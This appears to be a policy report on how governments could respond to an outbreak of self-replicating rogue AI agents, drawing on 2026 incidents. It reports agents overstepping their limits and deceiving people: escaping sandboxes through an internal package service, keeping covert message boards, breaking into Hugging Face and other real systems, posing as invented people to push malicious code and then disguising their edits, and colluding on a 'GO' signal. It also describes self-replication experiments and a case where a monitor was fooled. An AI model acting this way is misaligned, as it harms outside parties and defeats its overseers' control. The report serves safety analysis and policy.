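# Responses to an outbreak of rogue AI agents: which measures treat the symptoms and which treat the cause

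## What an outbreak would look like and how to tell a symptom from a cause

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so that it takes actions over many steps instead of only answering. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and plans again. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions, such as a web request, a server command or a payment, and feeds the results back in. Companies already use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents.

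A rogue agent acts against or beyond what its developer and operator intended, with no person in effective control of it. An outbreak is a growing population of rogue agents that copy themselves and persist on machines no responsible person supervises. Individual agents have already escaped control. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. A self-sustaining population would be a further step, and as of October 2026, researchers at Anthropic wrote that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

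If an outbreak began, governments would have to act within days. They could order takedowns and shutdowns, ban autonomous agents, license hobbyists, demand identity checks from anyone renting computing power, limit the training of more capable models, or make developers pay for the harm. Some of these measures would mainly remove the agents already at large, while others would mainly affect whether another outbreak happens and what it looks like. In an emergency, people can easily confuse the two.

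Existing definitions are mostly broader than "outbreak". *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines loss of control as a state in which a system has departed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. A bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 is broader still, covering any system that behaves contrary to human instruction or operates beyond its intended scope, so one disobedient agent on one laptop might qualify. *AI Loss of Control Risk* also proposes warning levels from 0 to 5, with isolated incidents in real use at level 2, widespread incidents with measurable harm at level 4, and harm at scale with corrective measures failing at level 5. An outbreak would probably start at level 4, and whether it reached level 5 would depend on the response.

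### Two ways of spreading

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, named the danger in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), which treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. People have since disagreed about what exactly an agent has to copy.

In agent-file copying, an agent copies only the small text files that define it and keeps calling a model that someone else hosts. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from March 2026, describes how this could work with OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for running agents. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 KB. In the essay's harmless example, a user tells her agent to copy itself and goes to bed. The agent rents a virtual server with her login, installs OpenClaw, uploads its files and starts the new instance. By morning, two agents with the same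 personality are running, and the model they call is still on its original host.

Weight copying reproduces the model itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication in this full sense, as an agent reproducing its model weights (the parameters that training produced), application code and runtime environment on other machines without human supervision. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about a terabyte, some twenty million times the size of the OpenClaw files. Some frontier models (those at or near the highest existing level of capability) may have more than 5 trillion parameters, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, and can run only in data centres.

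To survive, either kind of agent needs a server, a model and usually money. An agent that copies only its files can run on a very cheap server, or even a free one. It also needs a model provider that keeps answering its requests, and somebody eventually has to pay for the answers. *Personality Self-Replicators* lists gig work, prediction markets, new crypto tokens, donations and scams as ways for an agent to earn money. Many such attempts fail, though an agent can afford to work for far less than a person. An agent that copies weights doesn't need a model provider, but it must rent or break into hardware with enough memory to run the model.

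The number of companies that could cut an agent off depends on whether it copies only its files or also has its own model weights. An agent that copies only its files needs a host, a model provider and a payment service, any of which could refuse it. Once an agent has its own weights on a machine it controls, it no longer needs the model provider. A file-copying agent can reach this point by switching to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and nobody can recall afterwards.

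*Personality Self-Replicators* estimates that agents that copy their files would probably do about as much harm as computer viruses, through scams, phishing, spam, stolen computing time, and the expense of defending against them. The essay considers agents that copy their weights more dangerous, because a model that could do that could do much else. It also describes how selection could occur even if the agents aren't clever. Agents can edit their own files, so copies differ slightly, and the copies that spread best become the most common. Any countermeasure that removes most of a population but misses some of it therefore also selects for whatever traits the survivors had in common.

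### How far the ability has come

Researchers tested the separate stages of self-replication before anyone tested the whole process. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, covers obtaining weights, obtaining computing power and money, installing a copy, and keeping it running. One task is to pass a financial service's identity checks. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025 gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60%. Models were good at getting money and computing power but poor at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. The Institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions at that point.

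Within months, models were completing the later stages too, at least in the laboratory. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a single instruction to break into a server and set up a working copy of a model and its harness there. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse, compared with 6% for Opus 4, which was nine months older. Neither could copy itself, because Anthropic does not release their weights, so both installed an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller open-weight model that runs on a single data-centre chip, copied itself in 33% of runs. In a longer trial, the researchers started it once on a machine in Canada. With no further human input, it spread to the United States, then Finland, then India in 2 hours and 41 minutes,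 using a different software flaw each time.

Each target had one easy flaw, planted by the researchers, and no defences. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security experts also note that sending hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would attract attention. That is a good objection for a large model on a well-run network. It is weaker for a 27-billion-parameter model, which takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and weaker still on networks nobody monitors.

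The Anthropic work concerns unmonitored networks. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, and it ran at 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one). They also built a firewalled network of eight simulated Android devices and told agents to spread through it. GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Based on past trends, Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

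Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected in Nolan's report that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. He is right on all three points, and *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) notes that the researchers call their results an upper bound for the same reason. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that an outbreak is imminent, but it is better evidence about the trend, which policy has to take into account.

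The number of copies in an outbreak can mislead in either direction. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese account of the Anthropic paper, repeats the paper's arithmetic for Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that at its peak included more than 2 million machines, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. At 15 devices per copy, 2 million devices could run about 133,000 copies of a small model at once, with a combined output roughly equal to that of 40 Nvidia H100 chips. An outbreak like that would be nearly impossible to switch off but, for a while at least, fairly weak.

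These experiments measured what agents can do when instructed. It is less clear whether they would start replicating on their own. By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found no model attempting to replicate spontaneously. However, Air and colleagues cite earlier work in which over half the models tested did attempt it when they were under operational pressure and had access to a computing cluster. The most likely explanation is that agents copy themselves when doing so helps with their task. A person could also launch self-copying agents on purpose and then lose control of them.

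### From training run to harm

An outbreak would come at the end of a chain of events. A developer trains a capable model, and the training leaves it with tendencies nobody intended. The developer tests or releases the model, and an agent built on it escapes supervision. The agent acquires resources such as a login, a server, and some money. It then copies itself, and the copies do harm.

Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described the middle of this chain in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). An agent willing to bend rules contacts a cloud provider and moves onto hardware its developer does not control, and whoever is paying for that hardware may not know the agent is there. "They can't unplug you," Aguirre said. The agent can then spread by hacking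 more machines or getting money.

Breaking any one of these links would stop a given outbreak, so supporters of nearly every proposal can truthfully say that it addresses the problem. A root-cause measure would, if it worked perfectly, make later outbreaks less likely or less severe, including those from more capable models that do not yet exist. A symptom-level measure, even if it worked perfectly, would only reduce the number of agents now at large or the damage they do.

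We assume perfect success because people arguing about emergency measures tend to get stuck on whether a measure would work, and can overlook what it would achieve if it did. A takedown that removed every copy in an afternoon would be a great success, but the same developers would still be training the successor model by the same methods. A training standard targets the cause, even if it is so badly drafted that it might achieve nothing. Feasibility matters enormously to the final choice, but it doesn't determine whether a measure treats a symptom or the cause.

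Sorting measures this way does not rank them. For that, three further questions help.

A measure may be treating only a symptom if the activity can move elsewhere. An agent can change provider, for example, or a developer can change country. In 2021, a police operation involving eight countries seized servers and led to arrests over Emotet, a long-running piece of malicious software. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that Emotet was spreading again within a year.

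One test of a measure is whether it still works as AI systems become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, and the cost of building a system of any fixed capability keeps falling. A rule that binds only the few leading companies may therefore cover a dangerous ability for less than a year before it appears in a model anyone can download, though the delay is valuable if people use it to prepare.

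Another question is who a measure burdens, since it can score well on every other question and still burden people who had little to do with the danger. For example, Saxton put a one-billion-parameter model on the small computer that runs the lights at home and gave it a list of three devices, and the model tried to turn on a garage light that did not exist. A licensing rule for private agents would affect people like Saxton long before it affected a rogue agent on a rented server.

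### A hard case and an objection

Suppose most copies in an outbreak get into new machines through one flaw in a widely used program, and every affected machine receives the fix overnight. The copies can no longer spread by that route, and neither can any future model, so the fix looks like a root-cause measure.

Patching the flaw an agent used mostly treats a symptom, because it does almost nothing to reduce the severity of the next outbreak. In the trial by Air and colleagues, a single instruction containing no attack code was enough for the agent to exploit three different kinds of flaw. Each machine in that trial had only one way in and led only to the next, so fixing any one flaw would have stopped the chain there. On the open internet, an agent that fails at one machine can try others with different flaws. A more capable model would presumably find more flaws, including some nobody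 knows about yet. Page (2026) makes the same point in the title of an article, *You can't patch your way out of it*, about a prototype worm that uses AI to make decisions human hackers would normally make. An agent could also rent its server with a working payment card, which requires no flaw at all.

Whether a measure such as patching treats a symptom or the cause depends on its scale and duration. A standing programme that found and fixed flaws faster than new models could exploit them, and that reached even the TV boxes whose makers never send out updates, would make later outbreaks smaller. It would count as treating the cause for as long as the defenders kept up. The distinction is also a matter of degree. Most measures shift the odds of the next outbreak a little, so it is useful to compare how much each one shifts them.

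A sceptic can object that people use "root cause" for whichever link in the causal chain they want to regulate, and the reactions to the July break-in lend this some support. In the ABC News report, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, blamed extremely lax security around the test environment, and added that the agents had communicated with one another because training rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, of the security firm SentinelOne, called the episode negligence. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, cited it when calling for slower AI development. Each of them can be right, since a change in containment, company conduct, training rewards or the pace of progress might have prevented the break-in.

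The objection is correct about causation. When an event needs every link, nothing in the event singles out one link as *the* cause. But we can still distinguish symptom-level from root-cause measures by what carries over to the next model, and measures of both kinds can act on the same link. For example, tightening the one test environment that failed in July is a symptom-level measure, while requiring every developer to contain every future model under test, to a standard that rises with the model's ability, is a root-cause measure if the containment holds. Acting on an early link isn't automatically better either, since a limit on training in one country may only move the training.

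The objection is still partly right, because applying the test requires predicting how more capable models will behave, and people's predictions differ. Someone who blames the 2026 incidents on careless security will expect better-built test environments to hold. Someone who expects models to outgrow any environment people can build will count containment among the measures that only buy time. The two would classify the same measure differently, but their disagreement would be about a forecast that evidence can inform (the RepliBench trend is a start), not merely about which industry they would prefer to burden.

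A measure that treats only symptoms can still be worth using. If agents are draining bank accounts, people need them stopped immediately, and changing how future models are trained won't do that.

### An invented outbreak

The measures are easier to compare when applied to the same case. The case below is illustrative, and its numbers are assumptions chosen to be easy to work with, not forecasts.

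On the day governments first meet about it, 10,000 copies of a rogue agent are running, and the number doubles every week. Of these, 8,000 have copied only their agent files and call commercial models over the internet. The other 2,000 run open weights on rented machines. Weekly doubling is somewhat slower than the "doubling time of days" that Zhou and Freeman expect of a replicator running on household devices. The split is 80/20 because agent files are much easier to copy than weights. The files of all 8,000 agents total about 400 megabytes.

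After *t* weeks without interference there would be 10,000 × 2^*t* copies, or 160,000 after four weeks and just over 10 million after ten. Something would limit growth well before then, most likely a lack of money. If each of the 2,000 open-weight copies had its own data-centre chip, at an assumed $2 an hour, the bill would be $96,000 a day in the first week and over $1.5 million a day by the end of the fourth. The cost would be lower in practice because several agents can share one running model, but the population can keep doubling only if its income or its supply of stolen machines also doubles.

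By the same arithmetic, if a measure removes a share *f* of the copies once and the rest go on doubling weekly, the population is back at its old size after log₂(1/(1 − *f*)) weeks. Recovery takes a little over three weeks after a 90% removal and between six and seven after a 99% removal. Only complete removal ends the outbreak. Even then, the next model's agents start another, and the same calculation applies from however many copies there are when someone first notices them.

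## The agent incidents of 2026 and rules for testing AI models

In a series of incidents in 2026, AI agents, most of them undergoing tests, broke into systems belonging to people who had no part in the tests. No self-sustaining outbreak like the invented one has happened. Some agents left files, accounts and footholds on other people's machines, but as far as the published accounts show, the models kept running on computers that a developer or tester controlled, and nobody has described one setting up a working copy of itself elsewhere. The incidents still matter for policy because they are real cases of agents escaping supervision, and because the most obvious remedy is a set of rules for testing.

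### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best documented case ended with a break-in to the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to May, two months before the break-in. OpenAI was training new research models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were mostly meant to have no internet connection. But the agents could fetch software packages from an internal service called Artifactory.

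On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents it could not open. After a long search for a workaround, it tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but it left a file there. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database and guessed that other agents might be able to read such files. It left a note asking for the database, and over the following weeks the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May, partly by reading each other's notes, agents had found a flaw in Artifactory that let them reach the internet.

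According to OpenAI, whose technical report gives the exact dates, an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The staff who responded traced the activity to the test and to the notes in Artifactory, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

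By the next day, the agents had a new board, with messages encoded in folder names, and a new route to the internet. Some of them reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. On 10 July, one found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset. Between 11 and 13 July, agents combined these credentials with previously unknown flaws to run code on 41 of the processes that handle the site's datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

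KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, then announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI raised its own alarm on 19 July, when agents were attacking its internal network. This was eight days after the first break-in and nearly eight weeks after one of its own teams saw agents getting online. OpenAI connected the attack to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and disclosed its part the next day.

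### Tests with an open line to the internet

The Hugging Face agents broke out of a sandbox. In most of the incidents that became known over the next few weeks, the agents did not need to escape because the testers had connected them to the internet, by mistake or on purpose.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents across six runs. All three occurred during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model, Claude, was told that it had no internet access, but it did have access because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

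In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude stole and used that company's credentials. In the last, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then worked out that the target was real and stopped.

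The earliest of these attacks happened in April, about three months before anyone at Anthropic noticed. Anthropic had reached two of the victims by the end of July, and neither had noticed the attack. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately connected its agents to the internet to find out what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in late July. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, which is why both 10 and 19 are cited as the number of incidents. Willison (2026) quotes the figure of 19 from AISI's technical paper. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs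 (about one in five). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst of those runs, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, then posed as several invented people to press a maintainer into approving the change. When someone objected in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. Another agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed it on 28 July, when their general monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, a network that hides where data comes from, and they ended all the runs within an hour.

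Other disclosures are less detailed. In early August, Meta reported that a model in development had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured its environment, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Irregular mistakenly gave an OpenAI model internet access during a test, and the model found credentials and used them to operate a real website. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government learned of it only in September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). By then, OpenAI had begun to publish such cases in batches, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026).

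Another breakout followed on 20 September, even though OpenAI had just tightened its controls. An agent in training used a gap in the settings of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system caught it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it still took 2.5 hours to stop the job. This was much better than eight weeks, and the consequences appear to have been slight.

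### Careless testing or untrustworthy models

Many people in the industry blamed the incidents on human failure, and there is good evidence for this. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that closely watching agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring", and OpenAI's findings tend to support him. OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The agents also lacked the instructions and filters that customers' versions have. When OpenAI put the model into the ordinary ChatGPT software with its ordinary instructions, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100.

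The tasks were partly to blame. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt similarly led the agent to believe that it could not finish without going beyond the exercise, and nobody had told it to leave real people alone. Anthropic also initially described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model.

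The rival diagnosis is that the models are the problem. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* quotes Paul Christiano, until recently head of AI safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, who expects developers to train ever more powerful models that "take unintended actions in order to succeed at their task". Bad testing explains why those actions affected strangers, but not why a model that had been through its developer's safety training, and had never been told to deceive anyone, invented false identities to manipulate a volunteer. AISI said it had not seen risks from autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world before without specific prompting. The faulty prompts are at most part of the explanation, since in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had what it needed to solve the exercise as intended.

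Anthropic has largely withdrawn the explanation it relied on in July, that the models thought they were in a game. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident transcript and edited what it could see. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown individual outputs from the incident without the history, were much more likely to judge that the outputs came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned its way towards the belief that let it continue, and described the two faults as biased reasoning and recklessness.

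OpenAI found something similar in its training records. During a run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face case, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their environment, and the training then rewarded them for it. The rate of severe unauthorised communication between agents also rose. In one exchange, an agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face would be unauthorised and paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated that as permission.

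This evidence has limits. AISI says its analysis of what the agents believed is unfinished and the results so far are mixed. Anthropic's models pursued only the exercise they had been set, and never coordinated with other agents or hid what they had done. Some of OpenAI's agents read the message board, judged the hacking unethical and refused to join in. In a replica of the exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, its successor Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, still did so roughly 30% of the time.

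The frequencies don't settle the matter either. Anthropic's six bad runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while AISI's ten in 122 is about one in twelve. But AISI gave every agent an open connection and a hard hacking task, whereas Anthropic's total includes every run where a connection might have been possible. If anything, the comparison suggests that the opportunity to misbehave matters a great deal, which favors the first diagnosis. However, agents also have that opportunity in ordinary use, where customers give them internet access because they are of little use without it.

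Each diagnosis therefore explains part of what happened. Poor containment and inattention led to the damage to outsiders, and Anthropic is surely correct that none of its incidents would have occurred on machines that were really offline. The models' own tendencies are why containment was needed in the first place. Those tendencies matter more for this comparison, because an outbreak would take place on the open internet, among agents whose operators may have no containment at all.

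### Keeping models in and switching them off

Rules for testing and internal use follow most directly from these incidents, and OpenAI has largely written its own. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese account, reports that OpenAI does not think current research allows it to prevent harm through alignment alone (training a model to behave as its developer intends). During the research stage, OpenAI therefore relies mostly on isolation and monitoring.

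Frontier models now train in isolation from the live internet. OpenAI uses nested barriers, with a sandbox that limits what the model can access, a virtual machine that separates the job from the underlying computer, and a boundary around the whole cluster that blocks traffic to the outside. The layers have to be independent to be worth much, since in July agents used a single service, Artifactory, both to exchange messages and to get out. According to *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI also has its strongest models attack these barriers. That seems sensible, since agents found the holes in the earlier barriers before the staff did.

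A regulator would have to weigh the risk that a test without internet access underestimates how dangerous a model would be outside the test. AISI allowed access for this reason. Under its revised practice, staff must justify internet access for each test, fine-grained network controls limit where the agent can go, and purpose-built monitoring can block an action while the test is running. This compromise looks better than either unrestricted access or a blanket ban, but it depends on somebody deciding in advance which destinations are safe, and most people would have considered PyPI safe.

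The second safeguard is a way to stop a running model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system connected to every research job that runs a model. It cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and it does the same if the system itself fails. Researchers don't need to build a stop function into their own programs. The September breakout shows why such a system is useful, since TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that the kill switch failed.

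However, the 35 seconds begin only once somebody has decided to stop. On 27 June, the people responding to the alert knew which test was responsible and that agents were using Artifactory to communicate, but they let the test run. A faster switch would have made no difference. OpenAI's new rule on alerts may matter more. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If this rule had been applied in June, it would quite possibly have prevented the whole incident.

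A halt system also works only on the computers it is connected to. OpenAI can use its system to stop its own research jobs, but the system could not stop a copy of a model that had reached a rented server, or another developer's open-weight model.

### Deciding when a model may leave the sandbox

Containment ends when employees start using a model for their work. According to 日本時事新聞, an OpenAI model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk. Before employees can use a model, it must pass a safety review that tests whether it tries to get round security restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. An internal safety group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

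The reviews are only as good as the tests they rely on, which missed a lot in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures and restored access. Anthropic likewise admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment as serious as that of Mythos 5. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has now done so, but the next failure may well involve another combination that nobody has tried.

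Monitoring has a related weakness. When Anthropic ran its new chain-of-thought monitors on the old transcripts, they caught the other incidents they were tested on but missed the Mythos 5 one. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and its reasoning was so persuasive that the monitor reached the same conclusion. Separate monitors designed to block actions as they happen caught the incident reliably, which supports monitoring what models do as well as what they write.

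A more demanding approach would put the burden of proof on the developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe, and operators in aviation and nuclear power already have to produce them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. But OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because models acquire unexpected properties at each new level of capability. Nobody can yet predict a model's behaviour the way an engineer can calculate how a wing will bend under a load it has never carried.

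For now, a developer writing an honest safety case for a frontier model would rely mainly on containment and would say little about what the model would do if containment failed. Writing one would still have some value. If a developer had been required in June to explain in writing why its agents couldn't reach the internet, it might have consulted the team that had already seen them do so.

All of these safeguards cost money and slow research. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* puts the compute cost of the expanded monitoring at 20%. A company that skips the safeguards saves money and gets its results sooner, which is the usual reason for turning good practice into law. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to set safety and security requirements for developers and for the companies that host models. OpenAI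 has an interest in rules that resemble what it already does, but the request is reasonable.

### Duties to report

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, before the incidents, requires the largest developers to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The law does not require anyone to tell the public.

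According to KQED, the Hugging Face case fell outside the duty for two reasons. The law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the break-in did neither. It also excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. The second gap is odder because testing is where models have the fewest safeguards and where most of the known incidents of 2026 took place. Companies also give internal models limited attention under the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company applies SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, covers models in public use, but it covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight.

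A broader reporting duty would hardly have helped with the break-in itself. OpenAI went public two days after its alarm and Anthropic six days after finding its cases, both well within 15 days. The delay was in noticing the incidents. A deadline that starts at discovery doesn't help a company notice them sooner, and may even discourage it from looking.

A duty to report near misses would be more useful. If the reporting period had started around 26 May, when an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet from environments that were supposed to be sealed, a notice would have been due by about 10 June. That was a month before the agents entered Hugging Face. Although the state office might have done nothing with the notice, someone senior at OpenAI would have had to sign it, and the leaders who handled the 5 July outage did not know the message board existed.

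Reports also prompt other companies to look for incidents of their own. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement and found incidents that had gone unnoticed since April. The owners of the affected systems learned of them only because of that review. This is some of the best evidence the episode provides for any rule, and it suggests that reports should go to other developers and testers as well as a state office. OpenAI's current policy lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and the internal safety group decides disputed cases. This is better than publishing nothing, but the company still chooses which incidents to make public.

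### How far testing rules reach the cause

Under the first diagnosis, rules for testing and internal use treat the cause, as long as they cover every future model and get stricter as models improve. They would also have to bind outside testers such as Irregular and public bodies such as AISI, as well as developers.

Under the second diagnosis, the same rules mostly delay the problem. A perfectly sealed laboratory would still produce models inclined to cheat, and customers would then connect those models to the internet. OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and anyone who downloads an open-source model can run it without a monitor, a review or a halt switch. ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions reduced the rate of incidents a hundredfold, but if people run a model a hundred times as often as the testers did, they can expect about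 as many incidents as before.

The evidence so far favours the second diagnosis as an account of where later outbreaks would come from, mainly because Anthropic started from the first and moved away from it after its own experiments. Testing rules can still help. Laboratories have the most capable models before anyone else does, so an escape from a test could put a stronger agent on the internet than any the public can use. Preventing that would remove one of the worst ways for an outbreak to start. And if a review can block a model whose tests show that it deceives people or ignores the limits of its task, it gives developers a reason to change how they train, which acts on the cause under either diagnosis. This depends on tests that can find such tendencies beforehand, and the tests meant to do so failed in 2026.

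These rules would do almost nothing against an outbreak already under way. OpenAI has set as many as 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem, and its halt system could stop all of them in under a minute. The hypothetical outbreak also has 10,000 agents, but that system could not stop the 2,000 copies running open weights on rented machines. The other 8,000 call commercial models and would stop only if the companies providing those models could tell them apart from paying customers and cut them off.

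## Takedown campaigns and emergency shutdown orders

A developer's halt switch works only on the developer's own computers. To stop agents anywhere else, governments have to go through the companies the agents depend on. In a takedown campaign, police, security firms and service providers find and disable the machines and accounts the agents are using. In an emergency shutdown order, a government tells a company to restrict a model or stop running it. Either could start within days, so these would probably be the first measures tried.

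### Where a population can be cut off

Agents that call a commercial model are easiest to stop at the company that provides it. The provider receives every request they make and can close an account in seconds. Recognising them is harder, because a rogue agent asking for help with a server looks much like a customer's agent asking for the same help. A provider that can't tell them apart can still switch the model off for everybody, but this would severely disrupt its customers' work. The provider has no control over the 2,000 copies that run on open weights in the hypothetical outbreak, or over an agent that has moved to a competitor.

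Hosting companies can shut down more of the agents, since a copy on a rented server needs that server whichever model it uses. But a host doesn't normally look at what its customers run and may know little about who they are, which is why some proposals would require cloud companies to check their customers. There are also a great many hosts, in countries that respond to foreign complaints at very different speeds. A copy on a hijacked device, such as a TV box, has no hosting company, and the device's owner doesn't know it has been hijacked.

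Banks, card companies and cryptocurrency exchanges can freeze the accounts that rogue agents use. Copies that rent data-centre chips run up large bills, so a freeze would quickly disrupt them. It would have much less effect on agents running on free servers or stolen hardware.

Internet service providers and the organisations that run the domain name system can block or redirect traffic. This works on hijacked home devices, which hosting companies and banks cannot reach. However, the providers and domain organisations need to know which addresses to block, and innocent users may share those addresses. A blocked copy of an agent also stays on its machine and can resume when the block ends.

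The gaps in what each party can reach overlap. The model provider and the hosting company cannot reach an open-weight copy on a hijacked home device, and the bank probably cannot either, so a campaign that enlists all three still misses it. Only the network operator and the device's owner can do much about such a copy.

### The Emotet precedent

Police have already run a campaign like this against Emotet, which began in 2014 as a program for stealing banking details. It arrived as a Word document attached to an email, often a fake invoice, and infected the computer if the recipient enabled the small programs inside. Its operators later sold other criminals access to the infected machines.

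Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes how authorities from the Netherlands, Germany, France, Lithuania, the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Canada and the United States took over Emotet's network of several hundred servers from the inside in January 2021. They then redirected the infected computers to police-controlled servers. Emotet was still on those computers, but its operators could no longer send it instructions. National computer emergency teams received information so they could notify victims and start cleaning up.

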